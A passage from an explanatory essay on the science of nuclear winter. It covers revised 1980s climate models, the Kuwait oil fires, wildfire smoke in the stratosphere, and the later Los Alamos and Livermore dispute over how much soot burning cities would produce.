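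The physicist Fred Singer had raised the infrared effect and the clumping in 1984. TTAPS replied that the infrared effect was too small to matter. Singer was right that the effect mattered, but wrong to suggest that the ground might end up warmer than before the war.

Cess found an error in how the earlier models treated sunlight. To save computer time, they replaced the cycle of day and night with constant average light, which understates how much gets through smoke at noon. In one of his examples, 41 watts per square metre reached the ground under constant light and 55 when day and night were included, compared with 250 under a clear sky. Ignoring the light that smoke scatters had the opposite effect and cancelled about half of this error.

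The milder result became known as "nuclear autumn" or "nuclear fall", a fairly accurate name. Muench and colleagues estimated that a midsummer war would make the weather like that of May or September if there was little smoke, and April or October if there was more.

The biologists who wrote alongside TTAPS had said that nobody could exclude human extinction. Thompson and Schneider now judged a global apocalypse of that kind too improbable to deserve serious weight, but they still expected serious damage to harvests, including in countries far from the fighting.

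The letters in the journal's next issue show little agreement about what the new numbers meant. Rathjens and Siegel, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought 60 Tg might be the most reasonable smoke estimate and that even "nuclear fall" might be too strong a term. They pointed to a cooling of only 3.5 °C between 10 and 30 degrees north. Thompson and Schneider warned them against taking comfort from this, because the model was uncertain and failure of the monsoon rains could cause mass starvation. They were willing to keep the name "nuclear winter" if it also covered darkness, fallout and air pollution.

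Turco did not dispute the new results, but replied that a summer cooling of just 5 to 10 °C would severely damage farming. Sagan objected that the article had plotted the old TTAPS curve without its correction for the oceans, and that the new model put the smoke too low and rained it out too early. Thompson and Schneider answered that the gap between the old and new results stayed large even with the correction. They also rejected Sagan's idea of a threshold beyond which the effects become severe, because cooling varied so much from place to place and the choice of targets was so uncertain.

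### The two scientific assessments

By then, two large committees had reviewed the evidence. The US Department of Defense asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, for a report, which 18 scientists under George Carrier of Harvard completed in December 1984. The committee assumed that about 25,000 nuclear weapons, half of the world's total, would explode with a combined force of 6,500 megatons, and thought that a general war would come within a factor of two of this. Half of the exploded weapons were tactical and accounted for only 500 megatons.

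The National Academies chapter *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions* stated that the atmospheric processes were too complex to predict in quantitative detail at the time. The committee nevertheless concluded that severe effects over large areas were clearly possible.

The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of the International Council of Scientific Unions, ran a larger study. *Nuclear Famine* (Harwell and Harwell, 1986) reports that it involved about 100 physical scientists and 200 specialists in farming and ecology, from more than 30 countries. The participants set out to avoid both the mildest and the worst cases. The *Executive Summary* in SCOPE's first volume assumes a war of about 6,000 megatons and estimates that 50 to 150 Tg of smoke would remain after the first rain. About 30 Tg would be pure black carbon, enough to cut sunlight over the northern mid-latitudes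 by at least 90%.

If the war came between spring and early autumn, land under dense patches of smoke could cool by 20 to 40 °C within days. Average summer temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes could drop to those of autumn or early winter for weeks. After a winter war, the weather in many places might be hard to tell from that of a severe winter. SCOPE also thought that the monsoon could fail almost completely, and that smoke high in the atmosphere could cool the globe by several degrees for months or years.

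SCOPE's second volume examined what these figures would mean for food supplies. Its *Executive Summary* concludes that most of the world's population would be at risk of starvation, because food stores in many countries would run out before farming could recover. The biologists expected famine to kill more people than the explosions, which earlier studies had thought might kill several hundred million. "At risk" is weaker than a forecast of deaths. SCOPE tested how vulnerable crops and food supplies were to various amounts of cold, darkness and drought, and deliberately left readers to choose among them rather than calculating a single outcome.

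Its most important finding for the dispute over temperatures was that even the cooling in the physicists' lower estimates could devastate harvests. Crops can fail without a long freeze if they ripen too slowly to escape the first frost, get too little rain, or are exposed to one cold night at the wrong time. John Ahearne, writing in the magazine Resources, passed on the example of Japan, where a single day of freezing temperatures could destroy the entire rice crop.

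The smoke could also disrupt tropical rain. The study *Climatic response to large summertime injections of smoke into the atmosphere* simulated 150 Tg of smoke in another three-dimensional model. The circulation that lifts moist air near the equator doubled in strength for about a week, then became weaker than normal as the smoke spread south. Countries that depend on the monsoon would therefore suffer more harm than the drop in temperature alone suggests.

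In 1990 the TTAPS group lowered its 1983 estimate of how far temperatures would drop, as Browne (1990) reported in the *New York Times* article *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*. The group had not abandoned nuclear winter, and how much material would burn and how the smoke would behave remained uncertain.

### Did the new models refute nuclear winter?

Dunning (2011), in *Nuclear War and Nuclear Winter*, noted that some people call the idea greatly overstated, or even an invention of activists. Others thought the debate had been settled in its favor. In a 1989 letter to The Scientist, Thomas Malone declared the debate closed because the United Nations had accepted a report on the subject without dissent. The estimates don't support either side's claim that the question is settled.

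| Study | Smoke | Season | Cooling of land | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS (1983), single column | Over 200 Tg | Annual average | 35 °C | Half recovered in 1 to 4 months |
| Aleksandrov and Stenchikov (1983), 3-D | Similar to TTAPS | Annual average | 20–40 °C in continental interiors | Half recovered in 3 to 5 months |
| Covey and colleagues, 3-D, fixed smoke | Optical depth 3 | July / April / January | 25 / 18 / 4 °C | Smoke fixed for the whole run |
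| Thompson (1985), 3-D, moving smoke | 60 / 180 / 540 Tg | July | 14 / 23 / 26 °C | No removal of smoke |
| Robert Malone and colleagues (1986), 3-D with rain | 60 / 170 / 500 Tg | July | 10 / 20 / 30 °C | Smoke lifetime 105 / 180 / 217 days |
| Thompson and Schneider, 3-D with rain and infrared | 60 Tg and other amounts | July | Roughly 5–10 °C, the range in Turco's reply | Weeks |
| SCOPE, review of models | 50–150 Tg | Spring to early autumn | 20–40 °C under dense smoke, several degrees later | Weeks, then possibly a year or more |
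| Muench and colleagues, low estimate | 30 Tg | July | 7 °C | 2 °C after a month |
| Muench and colleagues, high estimate | 110 Tg | July | 13 °C | 10 °C after a month |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some give the average for a whole band of latitude and others give a figure for the middle of a continent. Scouras and colleagues attribute the spread in results partly to different assumptions and partly to immature models. Even so, the TTAPS figure was clearly too high as an average for land. Muench and colleagues described their own averages as three to six times smaller than some early estimates from column models.

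Better physics accounts for only part of that reduction. In Robert Malone's model, cutting the smoke from 170 to 60 Tg without changing the physics reduced the cooling from 20 to 10 °C. At a conference in February 1986, several researchers presented new estimates of the fuel in cities, some of them a third of the earlier figures. Others calculated that clumping could reduce the optical depth by up to a factor of three. With these numbers, a model that had previously produced something close to winter would produce an autumn.

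The case for famine survived much better than the case for a deep freeze. The high Air Force estimate reaches the level of cooling at which the biologists of 1983 expected American wheat and corn to fail, and the low one is well above the one degree that they thought Canadian wheat could not survive. Muench and colleagues thought the temperatures would be no worse than those of a moderately severe winter, for which the military should be well prepared. They also cited SCOPE's work on crops, which suggested that two summer months 2 to 4 °C colder than normal, with less sunlight, less rain and disrupted transport, might starve perhaps a billion people.

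The word "refuted" therefore fits the prediction of possible extinction reasonably well. It fits the 35 °C average less well, because the later models still came close to that figure with enough smoke, and it does not fit the prediction of famine. The cooling depended most on the amount of smoke, which is an input to a climate model. SCOPE acknowledged that nobody had measured the smoke from fires as large and intense as those in a nuclear war, and that all the estimates were extrapolated from much smaller fires.

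## What real fires and volcanoes showed

Scientists cannot run an experiment on the smoke from a hundred burning cities, so they have studied other fires and volcanic eruptions. Each reproduces part of the chain from explosion to famine, and a result for one part does not settle the others. A burning oil field produces a lot of sooty smoke but too little heat to lift it very high. A very large forest fire can push smoke into the stratosphere, but only a small part of that smoke is soot. A volcano can spread particles around the planet, but they come from gas and ash instead of burning buildings.

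### The forecasts for Kuwait

In the autumn of 1990 Iraq, which had occupied Kuwait, announced that it was prepared to set fire to all 363 of Kuwait's productive oil wells. The first wells burned on 22 January 1991, during the Gulf War, and Sagan appeared that day on the ABC television programme *Nightline*. Zimmer (1992), in the magazine *Discover*, quotes him as expecting effects "very similar" to those of Tambora, the Indonesian volcano whose eruption in 1815 caused the "year without a summer". Sagan thought crop failures were likely in South Asia and possible across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

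*A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), published in the Los Angeles Times eight days later, made the argument at greater length. Soot would enter the air at one rate and rain out at another, so the amount aloft would settle at a steady level. The sun's heat would lift the soot higher (self-lofting), where it would last longer. The smoke might cover South Asia, or even 20 to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere, and bring frosts that could ruin the rice crop. The article was more careful than the broadcast. It said that the smoke would not climb as high as Tambora's particles and that nobody could be certain of the result, but that the danger was likely enough to affect war plans.

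Fred Singer, the physicist who had criticised how TTAPS handled infrared radiation, debated Sagan on *Nightline*. According to the blog post *Kuwaiti Oil Fires* (2010), he expected the smoke to rise about 3,000 feet (900 metres) and rain out within three to five days.

Other scientists' forecasts fell between these two. Turco calculated that the smoke might reach the upper troposphere and cool the Middle East by up to 5 °F (about 3 °C). Richard Small, of the research company Pacific-Sierra, expected most of the smoke to rise no higher than two miles (3 kilometres). British and German teams predicted local cooling and no effect on the monsoon. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reported that Michael MacCracken of Livermore compared the worst plausible cloud to a bad day at Los Angeles airport.

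### What the aircraft measured

Iraqi forces lit most of the fires in late February. In *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, Hobbs and Radke describe flights through the smoke by two research aircraft between 16 May and 12 June 1991, when the fires were burning about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day.

Near the fires, the smoke behaved much as nuclear winter theory predicted for thick smoke. Its densest parts absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight and let only about 10% through. Bahrain, about 400 kilometres away, had its coldest May in 35 years, at about 4 °C below normal. Hobbs and Radke agreed with Sagan that parts of the Gulf had experienced something like a nuclear winter on a small scale.

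The effect did not spread. Even 1,600 kilometres downwind, the aircraft never found smoke above about 6 kilometres, well below the stratosphere, which began there at about 13. Rain could therefore remove the smoke within days, and Hobbs and Radke judged its global effect insignificant. The monsoon did not fail, and Thomas Sullivan of Livermore suspected from a simulation that the smoke had even increased rainfall in parts of Asia. Zimmer notes, however, that some areas farther north had 60% less rain than normal.

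Several assumptions had been wrong. The fires produced about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, roughly a twentieth of what some worst-case predictions had assumed. Brine surfaced with the oil, so salt made up about 30% of the mass of the merged plume and lightened its colour. The smoke particles attracted water and formed cloud droplets easily, although modellers had expected oily smoke to repel water. Sunlight did heat the smoke, by about 25 °C per day near noon, and some of it rose. But the fires were not intense enough to push it through the layers of stable air over the region.

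Errors of this kind multiply, because the amount of soot in the air is the daily output times the average lifetime. An output of 3,400 tonnes a day and a lifetime of five days would put 17,000 tonnes, or 0.017 Tg, in the air. Twenty times the output and a lifetime of 150 days would put about 10 Tg there, 600 times as much. That is still only a third of the black carbon that SCOPE had estimated for a major nuclear war.

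### How far the result applies to burning cities

The Kuwait fires count heavily against Sagan's forecast. He had named a region, a mechanism and a consequence, and the consequence did not follow. Singer was much closer about how long the smoke would last and how little it would matter, although most of it rose about three times as high as he had said. The British and German teams did best, which shows that a better forecast was possible with what was known in January 1991.

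Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes in *The Demon Haunted World*. He wrote that it had been pitch black at noon in the Gulf and temperatures there had fallen by 4 to 6 °C, but that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and Asia had been spared. He added that he "did not sufficiently stress the uncertainty of the calculations." This is a fair criticism of the broadcast, but his central estimate was also wrong.

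The failure is much weaker evidence about nuclear war. Turco told Zimmer that the smoke would always have been less than 1% of the amount from a full-scale war, and called comparisons with nuclear winter irrelevant. A declassified US Navy document published by GulfLINK (1996), a military archive on the Gulf War, adds that even a massive oil fire releases too little energy to push particles into the stratosphere, and that a nuclear winter would need many such plumes rising from several continents. As the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) noted, the result did not prove the nuclear winter theory wrong.

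Measurements of the Kuwait oil fires did affect some of the theory's numbers. In their 1990 calculations, the TTAPS group assumed that an average of 6% of burning petroleum would become soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6% in the merged plumes from the oil wells. They thought that a war would mostly burn oil in pools, and at two burning pools they measured 1.6% and 2.8%. Petroleum accounted for about 34% of the soot in the TTAPS calculations, so using the pool figures would reduce the total by 18 to 25%. This reduction is small compared with the tenfold uncertainty that Livermore had given for smoke in 1983.

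The Kuwait smoke was paler than forecasters had expected, but still slightly blacker than the TTAPS group had assumed for burning cities. Scientists describe the colour of smoke with the single-scattering albedo, the share of blocked light that the smoke scatters instead of absorbing, so a lower number means blacker smoke. The albedo was 0.5 to 0.6 in Kuwait, while the group had assumed 0.6 to 0.65 for cities. The unexpectedly pale smoke in Kuwait therefore doesn't mean that the group had made its city smoke too black.

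### Experimental burns and bombed cities

In late 1986 the US Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department deliberately burned 600 acres (2.4 square kilometres) of the Angeles National Forest, near Los Angeles. Science Musings (1986) describes how aircraft flew through the smoke to measure its volume and how much sunlight it blocked, two quantities the TTAPS group had only been able to estimate.

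Such a burn can improve the figures for forests, but it has limited value for cities. Hobbs and Radke give an albedo of 0.83 for smoke from burning vegetation, so it absorbs only about a sixth of the light it blocks. City smoke should be much darker because it comes partly from oil, plastics and asphalt. The burn was also tiny compared with the fires in the TTAPS baseline war, which covered a suburban area about 100,000 times as large.

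The only evidence from whole cities comes from the Second World War. Firestorms destroyed much of Hamburg in 1943 and of Dresden and Hiroshima in 1945, and mass fires burned Tokyo and Nagasaki. So a city can burn as the theory requires, and a single atomic bomb can start the fire. Hiroshima's separate fires took up to three hours to merge and together released perhaps 1,000 times as much energy as the bomb. Nagasaki burned without a comparable firestorm, so a nuclear explosion over a city does not always cause one. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) cites earlier research in which wind determines whether a mass fire becomes a firestorm, whose smoke rises much higher, or a conflagration, which spreads along the ground.

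Nobody measured how much soot these fires produced or how much of it reached the stratosphere, and there were no satellites to observe it. The lack of any obvious effect on the world's weather in 1945 is only weak evidence for sceptics of nuclear winter. Modellers who defend the theory estimate that the five wartime fires together put only about 5% as much smoke into the stratosphere as a war with 100 city fires would, too little for anyone to have detected at the time. That estimate comes from the theory under test, so it does not support the theory. Researchers also disagree about how much fuel a modern city contains compared with the cities of 1945.

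### Wildfire smoke that climbed into the stratosphere

The best evidence for self-lofting came from forest fires. On 12 August 2017, heat from wildfires in British Columbia and neighbouring Washington state drove five thunderstorms that carried smoke about 12 kilometres high. Peterson, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Wildfire-driven thunderstorms cause a volcano-like stratospheric injection of smoke*, used satellite data to estimate that 0.1 to 0.3 Tg of particles entered the stratosphere, about ten times the previous record for a single event. By the end of the month the smoke had circled the Northern Hemisphere.

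Yu, Toon and colleagues found in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* that the smoke then climbed from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months and that satellites could detect it for more than eight months. They ran a climate model with 0.3 Tg of smoke and varied the share of soot. The smoke reached 18 kilometres with 1% soot and 25 kilometres with 5%, and 2% matched the observations best. When the soot in the model did not heat the air, the smoke drifted towards the pole and soon sank out of the stratosphere.

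Toon, one of the original TTAPS scientists, said in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) that researchers had predicted this rise in the 1980s and were now observing it for the first time. The prediction succeeded, but the match in height is less impressive because the group had chosen the 2% figure to fit the rise. Separate measurements support both the figure and the heating. Scientists had measured a similar share of soot in smoke from a Californian fire in 2013, and *Observing the climate impact of large wildfires on stratospheric temperature* reports that satellite readings showed distinct warming at the centre of the 2017 plume within a week.

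A larger case followed in Australia on New Year's Eve 2019. In *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex* (2020), Khaykin, Legras and colleagues estimated that fire-driven storms put 0.4 Tg of particles into the stratosphere, give or take 0.2. Part of the smoke formed a rotating bubble 1,000 kilometres wide, which lasted more than 13 weeks, travelled 66,000 kilometres and climbed to an altitude of about 35 kilometres.

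The European forecasting centre's weather model did not account for how sunlight heated the smoke. Its forecasts kept predicting that the vortex would weaken and, with one exception, that it would stop rising. Each time, new satellite readings of temperature, wind and ozone corrected them. This is good evidence that the sun-heated smoke drove the rise. Robert Malone's group had reached the same conclusion in 1986 from model runs alone.

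These fires produced far less soot than a nuclear war would. The 2017 smoke contained about 0.006 Tg of soot, whereas Yu and colleagues cite a typical estimate of 0.05 Tg for each weapon used on a city. More soot should heat the smoke faster and lift it higher, so the wildfires make it more plausible that city smoke would keep rising if it reached the upper troposphere. Models predict that such smoke would reach 50 kilometres or more, far higher than any smoke observed so far.

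The smoke's lifetime in 2017 was about 150 days, 40% shorter than the standard model predicted, probably because reactions with ozone and sunlight destroyed the organic matter. City smoke contains more soot, which resists those reactions, so the shorter lifetime does not apply directly to it. But Toon acknowledged that a nuclear winter might be somewhat shorter than the models had predicted.

### What volcanoes test

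Wildfires have not yet put enough smoke into the stratosphere to test the last steps of the nuclear winter theory, in which a dimmer sun cools the surface and harvests fail. Large volcanic eruptions do test these steps, because they send sulphur gas into the stratosphere, where it forms fine droplets that spread around the globe and reflect sunlight. The TTAPS group used such eruptions to check its model. Tambora is the best example of the effect on food. The Los Angeles Times article described failed harvests from Newfoundland to the Caribbean, food riots in England and France, and famine in Ireland and Italy.

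The comparison has limits, because volcanic droplets mostly scatter light while soot absorbs it. Khaykin and colleagues calculated that, averaged over the globe under clear skies, the Australian smoke reduced the energy reaching the ground by 0.98 watts per square metre but the energy kept by the planet by only 0.31. The difference heated the smoke and the air around it. If the particles had absorbed almost no light, the two figures would have been nearly equal. An eruption therefore cannot show how a layer of soot warms the stratosphere, rises as it heats up, or darkens the ground. It also cannot show how much soot a burning city would produce.

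Eruptions can also hide the effect of a fire. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, while the Kuwait wells were still burning, and Zimmer noted that it might never be possible to separate their long-term effects.

### Which links have been observed

| Link | Closest observation | What nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb starts a firestorm | Hiroshima, 1945 | How often this would happen in modern cities |
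| Burning fuel becomes soot | Oil wells and pools in Kuwait | Soot from the mixed fuel of a whole city |
| Smoke reaches the stratosphere | Canada in 2017, Australia in 2019–20 | How much of a burning city's smoke would get there |
| Sunlight lifts the smoke | The same wildfires, to about 35 km | A rise to 50 km |
| Smoke stays up | About 150 days in 2017 | A lifetime of several years |
| The surface cools | Bahrain in 1991, and the globe after large eruptions | Cooling under thick soot across a hemisphere |
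| Harvests fail | After Tambora, in 1816 | Failure on the scale that SCOPE feared |

The largest gap is in the middle rows, between a burning city and smoke in the stratosphere. Even very large wildfires send little of their smoke that high. The Australian fires burned 58,000 square kilometres of forest in a season, which would produce 12 to 23 Tg of smoke by Crutzen and Birks's 1982 figures. Only about 2 or 3% of that amount reached the stratosphere. A firestorm in a city might send up a much larger share, because more fuel burns at once in one place, or a smaller share if the wind is strong. According to Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update*, the National Academies found in 2025 that existing models of smoke from urban fires were still inadequate.

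## Climate models since 2007 and the dispute over soot

Several of the scientists who revived nuclear winter research in 2007 had worked on it in the 1980s. Toon and Turco came from the TTAPS group, and Stenchikov had helped to run the first three-dimensional model. Alan Robock, a climatologist at Rutgers University, had published on the subject in 1984. By 2007, faster computers allowed them to drop several of the earlier models' simplifications. Covey's group had simulated 20 days with a fixed sea temperature, and Robert Malone's model had simulated the smoke for 40 days in an atmosphere 32 kilometres deep. The new simulations covered ten years and combined an atmosphere 80 kilometres deep with a full ocean model.

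The world's nuclear arsenal had shrunk by about two-thirds, but more countries had nuclear weapons, and the researchers now also studied a war between India and Pakistan.

### A hundred small bombs

Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, estimated the smoke from a war in which two countries each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs (15 kilotons) over the other's cities. The total yield is 1.5 megatons, compared with 5,000 in the TTAPS baseline. They calculated the fuel from population density and an assumed mass of burnable material per person. Because their data came mostly from richer countries, they halved the result for India and Pakistan. They assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. They estimated that 1 to 5 Tg of soot would remain in the upper troposphere after the first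 rain.

To reach the top of that range, the hundred fires would have to produce 6.25 Tg of soot if rain removes a fifth of it, as later studies of this war assumed. The fires cover 1,300 square kilometres, so that is 4.8 kilograms of soot per square metre. If 2% of what burns turns into soot, about 240 kilograms of material would have to burn on each square metre, more than twice what TTAPS assumed for inner cities.

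*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) used a NASA climate model to simulate the effects of 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere over Pakistan. In the model, the sun heated the soot and lifted it nearly to the top of the stratosphere. The soot took six years to fall to 37% of its initial mass, compared with one year for particles from a typical volcanic eruption.

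In this model each gram of soot blocked sunlight over 9 square metres, so 5 Tg spread over the whole globe has an optical depth of about 0.09 and dims direct sunlight by roughly 9%. This is much weaker than the darkness predicted in 1983, but it lasted for years, which gave the oceans time to cool. The Earth's average temperature was 1.25 °C below normal for several years and still 0.5 °C below after ten. Rainfall dropped by about 10%, and summers in the main grain regions of North America and Eurasia were several degrees colder. Robock and colleagues described these changes as less dramatic than a nuclear winter but longer lasting.

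They also tested how much the result depended on their assumptions. With 1 Tg of soot instead of 5, the effects on temperature and rain were about a fifth as large, which implies a cooling of about 0.25 °C. With 5 Tg and a simpler ocean model, the cooling was 1.5 °C. When they released the soot near the ground, rain removed about half of it within 15 days, but the rest still rose into the stratosphere. They left out the clumping of particles, which they expected to matter little once the soot had thinned out. The same climate model had simulated volcanic eruptions well, including the lifetime of the particles. *Climate and chemistry effects of a regional scale nuclear conflict* (Stenke, Hoyle and colleagues, 2013), by a Swiss group, later examined this kind of war with a different model and 1 to 12 Tg of soot.

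The climate part of the calculation had a fair amount of support, but the much-quoted cooling of 1.25 °C comes from the top of the group's range for soot. The bottom of that range would give a drop in the global average temperature that few people would notice.

### The American–Russian war again

*Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) used the same model for a war between the United States and Russia. It assumed 150 Tg of smoke if the whole arsenal were used and 50 Tg if a third were, taking both figures from earlier studies.

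| Smoke | Peak global cooling | Drop in rainfall | Time for smoke to fall to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg, pure soot | 1.25 °C | About 10% | 6 years |
| 50 Tg, soot mixed with paler smoke and dust | About 4 °C | Over 20% | 5.5 years |
| 150 Tg, the same mixture | 7–8 °C | 45% | 4.6 years |

At its coldest, the last ice age was about 5 °C colder than the present, and the 150 Tg case exceeded that cooling within a few years. After a decade the world was still 4 °C colder than normal. In summer, land cooled by more than 20 °C over large parts of North America and more than 30 °C over much of Eurasia. In Iowa the nightly minimum stayed below freezing for over a year, and in Ukraine for over two.

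The masses in the table are not directly comparable, because a gram of the pure soot absorbed about three times as much light as a gram of the mixture. The largest war therefore put up about ten times as much absorbing material as the smallest, not thirty times. Toon, Robock and Turco (2008), in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, calculated that 4,400 warheads totalling 440 megatons would produce 180 Tg of pure soot and cause 770 million casualties. Those 440 megatons are less than a tenth of the explosive power of the TTAPS baseline war.

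In 2019 Joshua Coupe, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen repeated the 150 Tg case in a second model, built at NCAR, with finer resolution and particles that could grow. The particles fell out sooner than in the 2007 simulation, but the cooling in the first few years was somewhat larger. The two models treat smoke differently, but both produce freezing summers in much of the Northern Hemisphere when they start with 150 Tg of smoke already in the upper atmosphere.

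### From cooling to famine

Lili Xia of Rutgers and nine colleagues worked out the effect on food in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*. They used a climate model to study six amounts of soot, most of them from wars between India and Pakistan (Responsible Statecraft, 2022). The amounts ran from 5 to 150 Tg. They fed the simulated weather into models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many calories each country would have once it had eaten its stored food.

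With 5 Tg of soot, about 255 million people would have no food by the end of the second year. The group's best-known figures are much higher, at over 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. The 2 billion figure applies to wars that produce 37 Tg or more, using several hundred bombs, most of them much larger than Hiroshima's. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) reports the earlier estimate on which these larger scenarios are based, in which 250 weapons produce 16 to 36 Tg of soot and kill 40 to 125 million people directly.

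The famine figures also depend on what people would do. Xia's group assumed that countries stopped trading food, that people ate half the grain normally fed to livestock, and that each country gave a survival ration to as many people as it could and nothing to the rest. More trade would save people in countries with poor harvests, while hoarding or a breakdown of transport would kill more. The group's assumptions are reasonable for calculating vulnerability, but the totals are not forecasts of deaths. Any error in the soot estimates also affects the harvest estimates, and in 2018 a group at Los Alamos argued that the soot estimates were badly wrong.

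### One war, one climate model, two results

Michael Mills of NCAR, Toon, Robock and Julia Lee-Taylor simulated the war of a hundred 15-kiloton bombs with a newer climate model in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014). Jon Reisner and eight colleagues, mostly at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the first nuclear weapons, studied the same war with the same family of climate model in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). Hess, a retired atmospheric scientist, compared the two studies in detail.

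| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the soot figure | Fuel per person and population density | A simulated fire in a suburb of Atlanta |
| Kind of fire | Firestorm, by assumption | Mass fire without a firestorm |
| Soot | 5 Tg | 3.7 Tg |
| Initial height | About 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 9 km |
| Early fate | 60–70% in the stratosphere within weeks | 78% of the soot below 9 km rained out within two months |
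| Time to fall to 37% | 8.7 years | 4.2 years |
| Effect on climate | Coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years, with effects for over two decades | Small changes in temperature, detectable for up to 5 years |

In one run, Reisner's group put 5 Tg of soot at the heights Mills had used and got a cooling similar to that in the earlier studies. The two groups therefore roughly agreed on what soot does once it is in the stratosphere, but disagreed about how it would get there.

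The Los Alamos group used its own fire model to simulate the explosion, the spread of the fire and the rising smoke, instead of assuming a height for the smoke. This was an improvement in principle, because Mills had chosen the height to match simulations of the Hamburg firestorm and of a Canadian forest fire. The group modelled a suburb of Atlanta for which it had data on buildings and vegetation, because scientists at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, were reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target.

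The two soot totals are close but come from opposite assumptions. Reisner's group assumed that there was little fuel and that all the carbon that burned became soot. They later said that, judging by measurements of burning vegetation, this overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. With that correction, the war they modelled would produce 0.04 to 0.4 Tg.

None of the Los Alamos simulations produced a nuclear winter, but this contradicts the 2007 paper on the same war less than it seems to, because that paper had not claimed one, at least in the sense of a deep freeze. Hess notes that the Los Alamos smoke lasted about as long as the smoke in earlier studies that started with 1 Tg, the bottom of the range that Toon's group had given. The more important question is whether such a war would cause a global food crisis or a disturbance that farmers could mostly cope with.

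### How much would a city burn?

In their 2019 reply, Robock, Toon and Bardeen mainly objected that the Atlanta suburb held too little fuel. Engineers who studied the bombed cities of the Second World War put the threshold for a firestorm at about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, with light winds and half the buildings burning at once. The figures in the dispute, converted to the same unit, cover a very wide range.

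| Place or simulation | Fuel (kg per square metre) |
|---|---|
| Atlanta suburb, inside the circle that the bomb would burn | 1.4 |
| Atlanta suburb, whole simulated area | 9 |
| TTAPS, suburbs (fuel burned) | 15 |
| Threshold for a firestorm | 40 |
| TTAPS, inner cities (fuel burned) | 100 |
| Hamburg, 1943 | 120–470 |
| Fifty largest urban targets in India and Pakistan, by Toon's estimate | 126–945 |

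The suburb is a poor stand-in for central Karachi or Mumbai. The high figures are also uncertain, because nobody has surveyed the fuel in those cities. Even for the Hamburg firestorm, an earlier simulation used only about 26 kilograms of fuel per square metre, according to *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, which Toon co-wrote.

Reisner's group answered with two more simulations, which Hess describes. With 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the fire produced about twice as much soot as before. With 720 kilograms, it produced only about six times as much, although the fuel had increased roughly seventyfold. The group explained that such an intense fire uses up the oxygen around it faster than the wind can replace it. With their correction for turning too much carbon into soot, the highest fuel load gives between 0.2 and 2.2 Tg for the whole war. This overlaps with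 the lower part of Toon's range but is well below 5 Tg.

But a shortage of oxygen may only delay the burning. Robock's group pointed out that the original simulation covered 40 minutes, while the great fires of the war burned for many hours. A simulation of that length could have ended before Hiroshima's separate fires had merged. Reisner's group replied that paper and other thin materials burn first and create the strongest updraft, while furniture and beams smoulder for longer but their smoke stays lower. This reply is plausible for a fire that peaks early, but weak if the fire turns into a firestorm an hour or two later.

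In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos scientists conceded that their simulated fire was not a firestorm, although the summary of their 2018 paper had called it one. They argued that a firestorm was unlikely anyway in the dense cities of India and Pakistan, where most buildings are concrete, unlike the largely wooden buildings of Hiroshima. Blast would knock many concrete buildings down, and rubble limits the air that reaches a fire. This seems to be their best argument, but they had inferred the construction mostly from satellite images, which do not show what is inside the buildings. Reisner later reported that simulated 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago had also failed to start a firestorm, which weakens the complaint that the Los Alamos result depended entirely on the suburb.

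The groups also disagreed about the weather. Reisner's simulation had dry, stable air. Moist air rising over a fire forms clouds and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher, as happened in the Canadian wildfires of 2017. In *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, Toon's co-authors varied the wind, humidity and stability of the air over a fire with 13 kilograms of fuel per square metre, close to the Los Alamos figure. Humidity raised the smoke more than any other change, while strong wind and stable air kept it lower. The dry, stable air in the Los Alamos simulation therefore probably kept the smoke down. But the same clouds could rain out more than the 20% of soot that Mills had assumed, as Reisner's group said, and the wind and humidity study did not model rain removing smoke.

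### The Livermore study

Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore modelled the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). They simulated single plumes with a weather model, then fed the soot into a global climate model, and ran the calculation with different amounts of burned fuel.

When the simulated fires burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, rain quickly removed the soot and the global climate hardly changed. At 160 kilograms per square metre, with a hundred simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled. ZME Science reports cooling of 1 to 1.5 °C, a range that includes the 2007 result. The dimming lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

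Wagman's group had roughly reproduced both results by changing the amount of fuel burned. This makes it much less likely that either side had made a gross error in its physics. Most of the dispute is therefore about how much material in a modern city would burn and how fast, which people could settle by measurement. The higher figure lies near the bottom of Toon's range for Indian and Pakistani targets, so it is not extreme. But it counts only fuel that burns, and a concrete city might contain that much without all of it burning.

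The shorter duration matters for food because a country can more easily store enough grain for one or two bad harvests than for ten. If Livermore is right about the duration, Toon's group could be right about the soot and still have overstated the famine in later years.

### The National Academies report

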